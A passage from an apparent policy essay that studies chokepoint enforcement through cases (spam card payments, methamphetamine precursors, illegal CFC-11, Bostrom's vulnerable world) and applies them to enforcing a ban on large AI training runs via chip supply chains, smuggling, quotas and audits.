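Domain registration also looked concentrated, with a single Russian company, NauNet, having registered almost 40 percent of the advertised domains. But NauNet was a poor target because sellers could choose from about 900 accredited registrars and buy new domains in bulk for less than a dollar each. Web hosting was also easy to replace, at as little as $30 a month. Merchant accounts, which shops need to take card payments, were harder to replace. A new one took days or weeks of paperwork, and the researchers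 found no provider who would supply a working one in less than five days.

Few banks were willing to take these sellers as customers. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for another four months and found that many sellers had changed banks, but only one of the banks was new to the researchers. The researchers suggested that American card issuers refuse certain online payments to banks on a blacklist. A few undercover purchases would update the blacklist faster than sellers could open new accounts, so r would be smaller than s.

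Something similar to that plan happened within a year. In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods and raised its fines. Brand owners also began to make test purchases and send the evidence to the card networks, which identified the seller's bank and told it to fix the problem or face penalties. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 25 pharmacy operations and 15 sellers of counterfeit software through two years of this enforcement. The researchers attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained records of about 170 complaints.

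In all but a few cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. Because accounts also disappear for other reasons, the researchers compared what happened to the next order in each case.

| What happened to the next order | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank took the payment | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
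| Another bank took it | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Accounts in the comparison | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints clearly drove sellers from one bank to another, but they did not obviously put pharmacies out of business. Pharmacies that had received complaints were slightly *less* likely to stop taking payments altogether than those that had not. The software figures look better for the enforcers, but the 38 percent is only six of 16 accounts. The sellers' own statements are better evidence of a collapse. In late November 2011, one software operation told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," wrote a member of a Russian-language forum, using the trade's name for counterfeit software. A week later, someone reported on a forum that every such operation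 had closed.

The software campaign worked better than the pharmacy one because a single large manufacturer targeted all the sellers at once and complained again whenever one of them found a new account. Eventually, a bank could expect trouble from any such seller it took as a customer. The complaints against pharmacies were less consistent, and the pharmacies had more money. PharmCash, for example, lost two accounts after complaints in mid-November 2011 and opened two new ones at the same banks. When it lost those too, it moved to two banks in China.

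Thirty days is a long time to leave an account open. If a seller can get a new one in two weeks, the formula predicts that the seller will have an open account for 30 days out of 44, or 68 percent of the time. That doesn't sound like a collapse, but sellers' financial losses explain some of the difference. Banks typically held back 10 percent of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days in case customers demanded refunds. On a long-running account this adds up to between 9 and 18 days' sales, and a seller who lost the account would probably lose that money too. Each closure therefore cost the seller far more than the few tens of dollars the enforcer had spent on a test order.

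The work required almost no optimization, only buying a product, looking up a bank and filling in a form. About 63 percent of the researchers' orders succeeded, so an enforcer whose order failed could usually try again. This means that p, as used in the previous section, was already high.

It didn't stay quite that easy, because the sellers fought back.

- Fourteen pharmacies began phoning customers to check their orders. Others asked for a driving licence or a prescription, or refused cards from issuers that investigators had used before.
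- Two software sellers kept their banks by dropping only the products of the manufacturer that was complaining. They went on selling other companies' software, and the manufacturer no longer had the right to object.
- Many pharmacies lied about what they sold. Close to 90 percent of their payments carried the correct category code in 2010, but by the last two months of the study about 70 percent carried a false one, such as groceries or cosmetics. A software seller ran its sales through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

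Investigators now needed varied names, addresses, phone numbers and cards, and a human investigator would have to think a bit harder about each purchase. But these defences also hurt the sellers. After one pharmacy operation demanded photo identification, an advertiser reported that only about 10 percent of his orders were being completed. Banks had a reason to close an account as soon as they learned it used a false category code, even without a complaint from a brand owner. Some sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin instead, apparently without success. Customers wanted to pay by card, and the sellers couldn't change that preference.

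Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, later studied the same approach against services that take websites offline for a fee. He concluded that cutting off their payments could limit what these services can do and made it riskier for them to accept payments.

### Two suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients

In the mid-1990s most American methamphetamine was made from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, ingredients in ordinary cold remedies. Both are hard to make. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, reporting on an investigation by the Portland *Oregonian*, says that only nine factories worldwide produced them. In theory these factories were a good chokepoint, because a few inspectors could probably have monitored them all.

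The United States acted further downstream in mid-1995, when federal agents shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the ingredients used to make methamphetamine nationally. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) used the sudden shortage as a natural experiment. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, admissions for treatment by 35 percent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 percent. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

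Those are huge effects for a routine action against two businesses, but they wore off quickly. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests were nearly back to their old levels within eighteen months.

The minimum cut explains both the disruption and the recovery. Closing two large suppliers removed a lot of volume at once, and the trade had no spare capacity ready. But other routes from the nine factories to the drug producers stayed open, so the trade could recover by expanding them. Some producers turned to pseudoephedrine tablets, which American law still treated more leniently. Congress extended the controls to these tablets in 1996, and the main limits took effect in October 1997. By then the price had been back at its old level for about two years. With r at 24 months and s at four, the trade was open 86 percent of the time.

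Later attempts had similarly mixed results. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) estimated that state laws restricting shop sales of cold medicines cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 percent. The laws closed off pharmacies as a source of tablets for small producers, but large producers in Mexico had other sources. When ingredients became scarce there too, the price of a pure gram of methamphetamine in the United States rose by 90 percent during 2007, from about $150 to $284, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Researchers have evaluated 37 controls on drug ingredients, most aimed at methamphetamine, and judged 14 effective.

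The Mexican shortage also pushed producers toward a different recipe that needs no ephedrine. The U.S. Department of Justice took this as a sign that the controls were hurting producers, since the older recipe gave a better product. That was a fair reading at the time, but Midgette and Reuter (2024) later described American methamphetamine as cheaper and more potent than in the wave of the early 1990s. By then, even perfect control of the nine factories would have made little difference to a producer who no longer needed them.

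This is the worst of the three records for anyone who hopes to rely on chokepoints. The routine part worked and needed hardly any search. To keep it working, somebody had to predict the next ingredient and the next recipe, then get a law through in a few months. That job is much closer to revising the rule than to watching a supplier, and it isn't obvious that a weakly optimizing system would do it well. (Congress didn't do it well either.)

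### A banned gas from eastern China

Manufacturers once used CFCs, gases that destroy the ozone layer, in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production and trade of CFCs rather than pursuing the hundreds of millions of people who owned those products. A fairly small number of chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. Governments had to report how much their factories produced and cut that amount on a fixed timetable.

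The Montreal Protocol required countries to phase out CFC production by 2010 (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*). They mostly did. An enforcer working from this design needs a list of factories, a table of permitted tonnages and someone to compare the two. The protocol's enforcers also had an advantage that drug agents never had, because CFC producers could obey the rule and keep their customers by selling permitted substitutes.

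Around 2013, about three years after the deadline, emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, began to rise when they should have been falling. Scientists published the finding in 2018. They then established that the rise came from new production, in breach of the ban, and not from leaks in old foam and refrigerators, which still hold large amounts of the gas.

The source was hard to locate because the signal becomes more diffuse as the gas spreads through the atmosphere, Matthew Rigby, one of the scientists, told the magazine Eos. Stations outside Asia recorded what looked like normal declines. Two stations in eastern Asia, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, recorded spikes whenever polluted air drifted over them, and the spikes grew after 2012. The team ran models backward from those measurements to find where the air had come from, and traced about 7,000 extra tonnes a year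 to eastern China, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* put this at 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The global increase was therefore between 12,000 and 17,500 tonnes a year, and about half of it came from unknown sources. The Conversation (2019) noted that the study had exposed gaps in the networks that detect regional emissions, and that Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal factories over the previous several years.

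Emissions from eastern China then dropped substantially between 2017 and 2019, and global emissions in 2019 were well below those of the preceding years. Publicity probably helped, though this can't be tested. The amount of illegal gas was too small to set back the ozone layer's recovery very much.

The violation didn't show up in the paperwork for five years because illegal factories don't report their production. An enforcer that only compared reported tonnages with permitted ones would have missed it. Atmospheric measurements revealed it because the product escapes into the air and the producers couldn't stop it. The measurements were routine, and shell companies couldn't have changed them. Tracing the spikes to two provinces took expertise, but it was the kind that a competent specialist applies to any gas. Local police and inspectors then had to find the factories, with two provinces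 to search instead of the world.

### A bomb anyone could make

All of these trades needed something that ordinary people could not easily supply. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a dangerous technology that does not. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom supposes that research had instead shown that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

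Bostrom considers what a government might try. It could ban nuclear physics to keep the discovery secret, but physicists who lost their jobs would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would find it anyway. The government could ban the materials, but metal is everywhere, and even if police confiscated window panes, broken glass would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time. Some people would hide batteries before the authorities arrived. Penalties would fail as well, because a few people would want to destroy a city whatever the punishment. He thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which is over 8,000 people today.

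In the network, each household with a window and a battery is a complete route that shares nothing with the others, so the minimum cut is as large as the number of households. Real nuclear weapons are the opposite case, which is a large part of why inspectors can keep track of them by accounting for kilograms of material.

Bostrom concludes that only extremely effective preventive policing would work. In the system he describes, everybody would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would analyze the recordings as they come in and flag anything suspicious for an officer, who could talk to the wearer or send a drone or the police. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. He leaves out most of the arguments against such a system because he considers them well known.

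This system doesn't need a brilliant plan, because the software only sorts recordings and the officer only follows a procedure. A fairly mild AI could probably do either job. An enforcer without a chokepoint can therefore avoid searching for a clever plan if it is willing to watch everybody. That would be a terrible mandate, and the enforcer would make many mistakes. If the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of its 8 billion wearers each day, officers would have 800,000 false alarms to deal with daily. Weak optimization wouldn't prevent this, because it only limits how hard the enforcer searches for a plan.

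Chokepoints can also be created, at least early on. Bostrom's example is DNA synthesis, which makes genetic material to order and might one day help someone make a dangerous virus. If anyone may buy a synthesis machine, such a virus could be made in any garage. But if a few closely monitored companies own the machines and sell the results as a service, nearly everyone who wants synthetic DNA has to go through them. He adds that a dangerous new technology may need special equipment and expertise for its first several years. That is the time to create a chokepoint, because machines already in thousands of garages would be hard to collect.

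### Where routine action was enough

Routine action did best against counterfeit software and, for about two decades, against CFCs. Evaders needed a bank willing to take their customers' cards in the first case and a chemical plant in the second, and they couldn't replace either quickly. The methamphetamine trade, by contrast, found new suppliers in four months. Concentration alone doesn't predict these outcomes, since ephedrine came from only nine factories and a single registrar had almost 40 percent of the spam domains.

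The enforcers also had to cover all or nearly all of the trade. The software manufacturer complained about every seller and every new account. But the pharmacy campaign left gaps that the pharmacies moved into, and the agents who closed two ephedrine suppliers left the rest in business. Closing the last few routes takes persistence but not much imagination, if somebody has a complete list.

Chokepoint enforcement was easier when the suppliers and intermediaries had more to lose by cheating than by cooperating. A bank could drop a few spammers and keep its other customers, whereas continuing to serve the spammers risked fines and, in the worst case, expulsion from the card network. A CFC manufacturer could switch to making substitutes. A small chemical supplier that makes most of its money from drug producers has no such reason to cooperate, so an enforcer has to treat it as another evader.

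Enforcement also required a way to detect failure that didn't depend on the evaders' honesty. Test purchases served this purpose for spam, price and purity data for methamphetamine, and air samples for CFC-11. At one point the air samples were too sparse to trace half of the extra gas to a source. An AI training run releases nothing into the air that a station in another country could detect, so an enforcer of the training ban would have to find some other sign.

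Finally, all three prohibitions could tolerate leaks. Spam is a business, so it shrinks if most sales fail, and the ozone layer can survive a few thousand tonnes of CFC-11. Bostrom shows how much this matters by comparing two weapons that a team of five with modest skills could make in a year. If each team could make only one bulky, low-yield nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it could make a virus that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably be gone within a few years.

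The training ban may be closer to the virus case, because its supporters fear that a single successful run could cause the harm the ban is meant to prevent. Suppose that 20 groups each try once to get around a chokepoint that stops each attempt, independently, 95 percent of the time. That rate would ruin a spam business, but the chance that at least one group gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. To lower that chance to 10 percent, the chokepoint would have to stop each attempt about 99.5 percent of the time.

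## Controlling the production and sale of advanced chips

Every training run above the limit needs advanced chips, so an enforcer of the ban would begin with the companies that make and sell them. Few industries are better suited to chokepoint enforcement than the chip industry near the top of its supply chain. Enforcement is harder further down, where the chip trade starts to resemble the trade in cold tablets.

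### From lithography machines to buyers

Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon wafers. The most advanced factories depend on ASML's machines, which use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. TSMC still manufactures almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (updated November 2026).

TSMC's logic wafers do the computing, but they need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply data fast enough. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory, and TSMC packages it with the logic, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes. Epoch AI found that four American designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 percent, by value, of the world's HBM and of TSMC's main advanced packaging process in 2025.

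Other companies then build the chips into servers, which they sell to cloud providers, AI developers and resellers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

| Step | Number of firms | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | 1 | ASML |
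| Leading-edge logic for AI chips | 1, very nearly | TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Advanced packaging | 1, very nearly | TSMC |
| Chip design | 4 | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon (over 90% of HBM and advanced packaging) |
| Servers | Several | Supermicro, Dell, Asus and others |
| Buyers | Very many | Cloud providers, AI developers, resellers |

The products at the top of this table have fewer manufacturers to monitor than nuclear-related products do. Each type of nuclear-related product that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

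Leaving aside China's own chipmakers for now, the minimum cut is one, and the enforcer can choose either ASML or TSMC. ASML is a poor choice. The four designers used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic in 2025, and most of the rest went into other products, such as phones. Restricting lithography machines would affect all of these products, and TSMC could still make AI chips for years with the machines it already owns.

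The packaging line is a better chokepoint because nearly everything that passes through it is an AI chip. An enforcer could count or stop AI chips there without disrupting the production of phone chips. A stoppage would also take effect quickly, since logic and memory can't be used for training until they are packaged. HBM is almost as specific to AI, but its production is split among three companies in two countries.

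### Counting and chasing

Licensing a handful of factories takes hardly any search. American rules already require the factory and the packager to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip when the designer ordering it lacks approved or authorized status. An enforcer using this presumption does not have to work out what an unfamiliar chip is for, because the designer has to show that it is harmless.

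The number of chips is not much of an obstacle either. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPU chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Recording each serial number as the chips leave a packaging plant is tedious, but no harder per chip than it would be for 800. Licensing officials already work at this sort of scale. Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* counts 218 staff in the American licensing division, who review more than 30,000 applications a year, or about 138 each.

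Once chips are in servers that have changed hands a few times, tracking them becomes a different task, though part of it is still comparing totals. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes Bloomberg reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at the company's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Customs records show a similar gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

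Anyone with the records, including a weakly optimizing enforcer, could have found either gap by subtraction. But the enforcer cannot tell from subtraction alone what happened, so somebody has to go and ask. Epoch AI allows that none of Megaspeed's 50,000 processors may have gone to China, and two countries' trade figures often disagree for mundane reasons.

Small dealers leave no such gap. *Wall Street Journal* reporters found more than 70 distributors of banned chips in China in 2024, many of them selling dozens of chips a month. One Shenzhen merchant on Epoch AI's list of known cases had moved 60 chips. Investigators would need more than 1,300 cases of that size to match the largest on the list, which involves about 80,000 chips. Each small case would take about as much effort as a large one, perhaps more, because small dealers keep worse records. Investigating small dealers is pursuit,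 and the chance that an ordinary action succeeds (p, in the earlier notation) is low.

An enforcer could not ignore small dealers under the training ban, because even a small lot of chips is enough for a forbidden run. If 16 H100s need about four years to reach the ban's limit of 10^24 FLOP, 250 need about three months. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in that quarter, so a leak of one part in 8,000 of those shipments would be enough. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, small lots would matter less, because a three-month run would take about 25,000 H100-equivalents, far more than a small dealer could supply.

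### What American controls have caught and missed

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which is the closest any government has come to attempting this task. The policy has performed badly compared with what a training ban would require, though less badly against its stated goals.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total AI computing power. Epoch combined two calculations to produce the estimate. One scales up known cases of diversion to account for undetected ones, and the other multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by what a typical dealer sells.

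Known smuggling cases total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Most of the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate is about how much smuggling goes undetected. Its central assumption is that about 25 percent is detected, a guess based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates of smuggling were lower, but their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. It estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000.

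Two cases, both still allegations, make up almost 90 percent of the known total. One is Megaspeed. In the other, prosecutors charged three men in March 2026, including a co-founder of an American server maker, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. That company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

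On 8 December prosecutors added a Chinese businessman to the first case and accused him of concealing that some orders were for Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). In April, Epoch AI had treated the two cases as separate. If both cases include some of the same servers, the known total is somewhat too high.

In another recent case, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

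The server maker in the $2.5 billion case was supposed to be a gatekeeper, and it had a compliance team to catch diversion. Prosecutors say the accused, two of whom worked for the company, deceived that team. That is a failure of Kraakman's reliability condition. A company may want to stop diversion while some of its managers, who earn their money from sales, do not.

Still, the smuggled chips were only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. A spammer who could get only 3 percent of his orders past the banks would have quit. But 660,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for more than 2,600 simultaneous three-month runs at the ban's limit, or 26 runs at 10^26 FLOP.

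The idea of a chokepoint is not to blame for all of this. American officials never tried to track every chip. For most of the period, a company in Malaysia could buy advanced chips without a licence, and Chinese companies could legally rent them in foreign data centres. Changes in the rules also made smuggling more attractive. In April 2025, the US government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In about three months after that, dealers sold over $1 billion worth of smuggled AI chips, according to the *Financial Times*.

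The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is responsible for the controls, is small. Its enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in the 2026 fiscal year, its head told Congress in July. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked for $301 million and 669 positions, and for 65 officials stationed abroad instead of 25. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, or more than 11,000 for each of the 25 officials abroad, who also deal with many other goods. GAO, the US government's auditor, found that the bureau as a whole grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024 and had no long-term plan for how many people it needs.

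Kessler said his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. If that is right, they lack people to follow leads, not clever ways of finding them. More staff of ordinary ability would help, and so would a weakly optimizing AI system that compares invoices.

Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The largest recent settlement concerned chipmaking equipment rather than AI chips. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over illegal shipments of its machines. Illegal shipments therefore also occur upstream in the supply chain, but Applied Materials had a known address, a lot of money and an export business to protect, which a small reseller tends to lack.

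### Five more countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, now requires exporters to obtain a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. The rule also covers foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and those already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also leaves chip factories and packagers with fewer ways to clear a chip from a designer without approved or authorized status.

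The remote-access rule closes a route that had been open to anyone with a credit line. The list of countries is less convincing. The big Southeast Asian diversions allegedly began in 2024, so BIS took about two years to respond. If smugglers need six months to set up in an unlisted country, and BIS again needs two years to add it, a route would be open 80 percent of the time by the formula r/(r + s). BIS can respond faster, because the Commerce Secretary may add countries without a new rule, but officials must first notice that the trade has moved.

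A worldwide licence requirement would not have this weakness, since smugglers would have no unlisted country to move to. The Biden administration wrote one in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS never enforced it and rescinded it in the same document that added the five countries. A worldwide requirement would bring many more applications, most of them from honest buyers, but reading applications needs less search than any other part of the work, and much less than guessing which country smugglers will use next.

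### Chinese replacements

Some of the chips in China were made there, rather than bought legally from TSMC or smuggled in. Huawei designs AI chips called Ascend, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has made advanced chips without EUV machines. In 2022 SMIC surprised outside experts by reaching what the industry calls the 7-nanometre generation. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that SMIC used older lithography machines and built up each fine pattern from several coarser exposures. CSIS forecast that China would produce about 1.9 million AI chips in 2024 and 2025 combined.

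EUV has been harder. CSIS reported that Huawei was testing a prototype EUV machine and aimed to make 5-nanometre chips with it in 2026 and reach volume production in 2027. Huawei was also exploring a different light source based on electron beams. Epoch AI still describes Huawei as stuck on 5-to-7-nanometre-class processes. Huawei's main plan for getting around this is to stack logic vertically, and Epoch AI expects its first such chip in 2030.

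Memory currently limits Huawei even more. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, falling to 11 times as much in 2028 because Chinese memory production will grow. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total computing output in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

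The data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives some idea of what Huawei can do with its chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the site, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, the power for its computers at 170 megawatts, and its cost at $6.4 billion. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while a large cluster of actual H100s needs about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, excluding cooling. Epoch AI expects the site to grow by about 74 percent by early 2028, but worldwide sales of new AI computing power are doubling every nine months.

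People who think the controls opened a lasting gap see these figures as nearly conclusive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. It adds that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes much of the gap to controls on chipmaking equipment, which make large-scale production more expensive, and part of it to unreliable software for Chinese chips.

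Others think the controls sped up the replacement of American chips by giving Huawei a captive market. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) warns that strict controls shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and let increasingly capable Chinese chips take their place. Part of the essay's argument assumes that AI progress had plateaued, which the rest of 2026 disproved, but its point about lost customers doesn't depend on that assumption.

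It is hard to know how much the controls pushed China to replace American chips with its own, because China was building chips before the controls began and has not always wanted American ones. When the US lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. When President Trump agreed to allow H200 sales, with the US government taking 25 percent of the price, China attached its own conditions to protect domestic suppliers. China would probably have subsidized Huawei even without the controls, since it turns down American chips it could buy, although it presumably does so partly because it fears being cut off again.

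The evidence for faster replacement comes mostly from bans on selling finished chips, which give Chinese developers a reason to buy from Huawei. The evidence for a lasting gap comes mostly from controls further up the supply chain, on EUV machines and memory, which make it harder for Huawei to supply those developers.

The gap between two countries' computing power matters in a race, but an enforcer of the training ban has to care about the absolute amount. A country can be far behind and still have much more computing power than the ban allows. Horinger could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and 10^26 in about a month. In a related point, CSIS argued that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips for one leading developer. Its suggestion that China might keep pace with American clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 chips looks optimistic compared with Horinger,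 but the ban's limit is thousands of times lower.

### A limit on production

An enforcer could limit how many chips factories make instead of controlling who buys them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that includes production quotas, licences, a global registry and limits built into chips. It compares checks at the point of sale to payroll taxes, which employers withhold before workers are paid.

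A quota is among the least demanding forms of enforcement. The paperwork would resemble the Montreal Protocol's but cover far fewer factories, because TSMC makes nearly all advanced chips.

However, the amount has to be measured in computing power rather than number of chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65 percent in number but doubled in computing power, because the newer chips were more powerful. An enforcer counting only chips would have missed an increase of about a fifth in the average computing power per chip.

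A more serious problem is that a quota does not cover chips already sold. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3 percent of the world's stock, the whole stock was about 22 million at the end of 2025. Because sales have been doubling every nine months, roughly half of the world's computing power is always less than nine months old. Delaying a quota by nine months therefore about doubles the computing power it does not cover.

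A quota limits the number of new chips but doesn't determine who gets them. The richest evader can outbid a hospital, and scarcity makes smuggling more profitable. Dealers in China already charge up to about twice the manufacturer's price. The quota would also restrict people who only want to run finished models, even though the ban allows them to. Customers short of AI chips have no substitute to buy, unlike users of CFCs, so governments would face constant pressure to raise the limit.

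Al Ramiah and colleagues do not claim that quotas would work alone. They compare technical limits, tracking and regulations to the legs of a tripod, which falls over if one is missing. A quota would mainly allow more time to build the registry, because it slows the growth of the stock of chips that officials have to register.

### A club of suppliers

Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under it, the main supplier countries (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any country that an international AI agency had not certified as following its safety rules. A country that later complied could buy chips again.

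The agreement would start with a registry, and Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough at first. A chain of custody would follow, making the last registered holder of a missing chip responsible for it. This would give every company in the chain a reason to check its customers, just as banks had a reason to check theirs once card networks started fining them for serving spammers. Later stages would add security features to the chips and then withhold chips from countries outside the agreement.

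Belfield expected three objections: that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown chips, that it would divide the world into countries that may have the technology and countries that may not (a common complaint about the nuclear treaty), and that it might antagonize China. He answered the first by saying that most assessments found little smuggling and put independent production years if not decades away. Smuggling has since proved to be a bigger problem than that, but the production estimate has been more accurate, at least for chips that can compete with Nvidia's.

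He also argues that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is soon out of date, so a country that loses access falls behind. That is true of a company trying to stay at the frontier, but it doesn't help enforce a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP, because an H100 can do as much arithmetic in 2030 as it could when it was new.

The club's other weakness is that it may not include China. Belfield thought an agreement among American allies more likely than one that included China. Without China, every improvement at SMIC and Huawei weakens enforcement further, and the enforcer can respond only by restricting machines and memory. If China joined and let inspectors in, counting SMIC's chips would involve the same technical work as counting TSMC's. Whether Chinese replacement defeats chokepoint enforcement therefore depends less on engineering than on whether China joins.

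Within the club, Belfield would rely on random audits, which give a mild enforcer an advantage. An auditor would pick chips from the registry at random and ask the holder to produce them. If a smuggler has diverted 250 H100s and the auditor checks 1 percent of all chips, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92 percent. Checking 2.1 percent raises the chance to 99.5 percent, the rate required in the earlier example with 20 groups. If the smuggler used 100 newer chips, each equivalent to two and a half H100s, the auditor would have to check about 5 percent for the same chance.

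Choosing which chips to audit at random takes no optimization, and evaders cannot predict which chips the auditor will ask for. It does require a complete registry and many checks. The auditor has to find a missing chip before the run ends, so it would have to sample 2.1 percent of chips about every three months. For a stock of 22 million H100s, that is about 460,000 checks a quarter, or more than 1,500 for each person in the BIS enforcement unit. People could not do this many checks in person, which is one reason Belfield wants chips that can prove their location remotely.

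The auditor must also be able to tell whether the chip on the shelf is the one in the registry. Prosecutors in the $2.5 billion case say the accused prepared the warehouse for both the manufacturer's auditors and a Commerce Department inspection.

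## Checking declared computing sites

An auditor who finds every registered chip in its rack still doesn't know what the chips have been computing. Under the training ban, a data centre is allowed to run finished models, but the same chips could also train a forbidden one. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because uranium that is legal in a power station can also end up in a bomb. Many proposals for checking data centres borrow the inspectors' methods.

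### How nuclear accounting works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, treats uranium and plutonium roughly as a bank auditor treats cash. A state declares its nuclear facilities and the material in each one. For each facility, inspectors then check a balance over a set period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

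With perfect measurements and no theft, the balance would be zero. Real measurements have errors, especially when the material is liquid or powder inside pipes. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 percent, the balance could be wrong by 80 kg even though nobody has taken anything.

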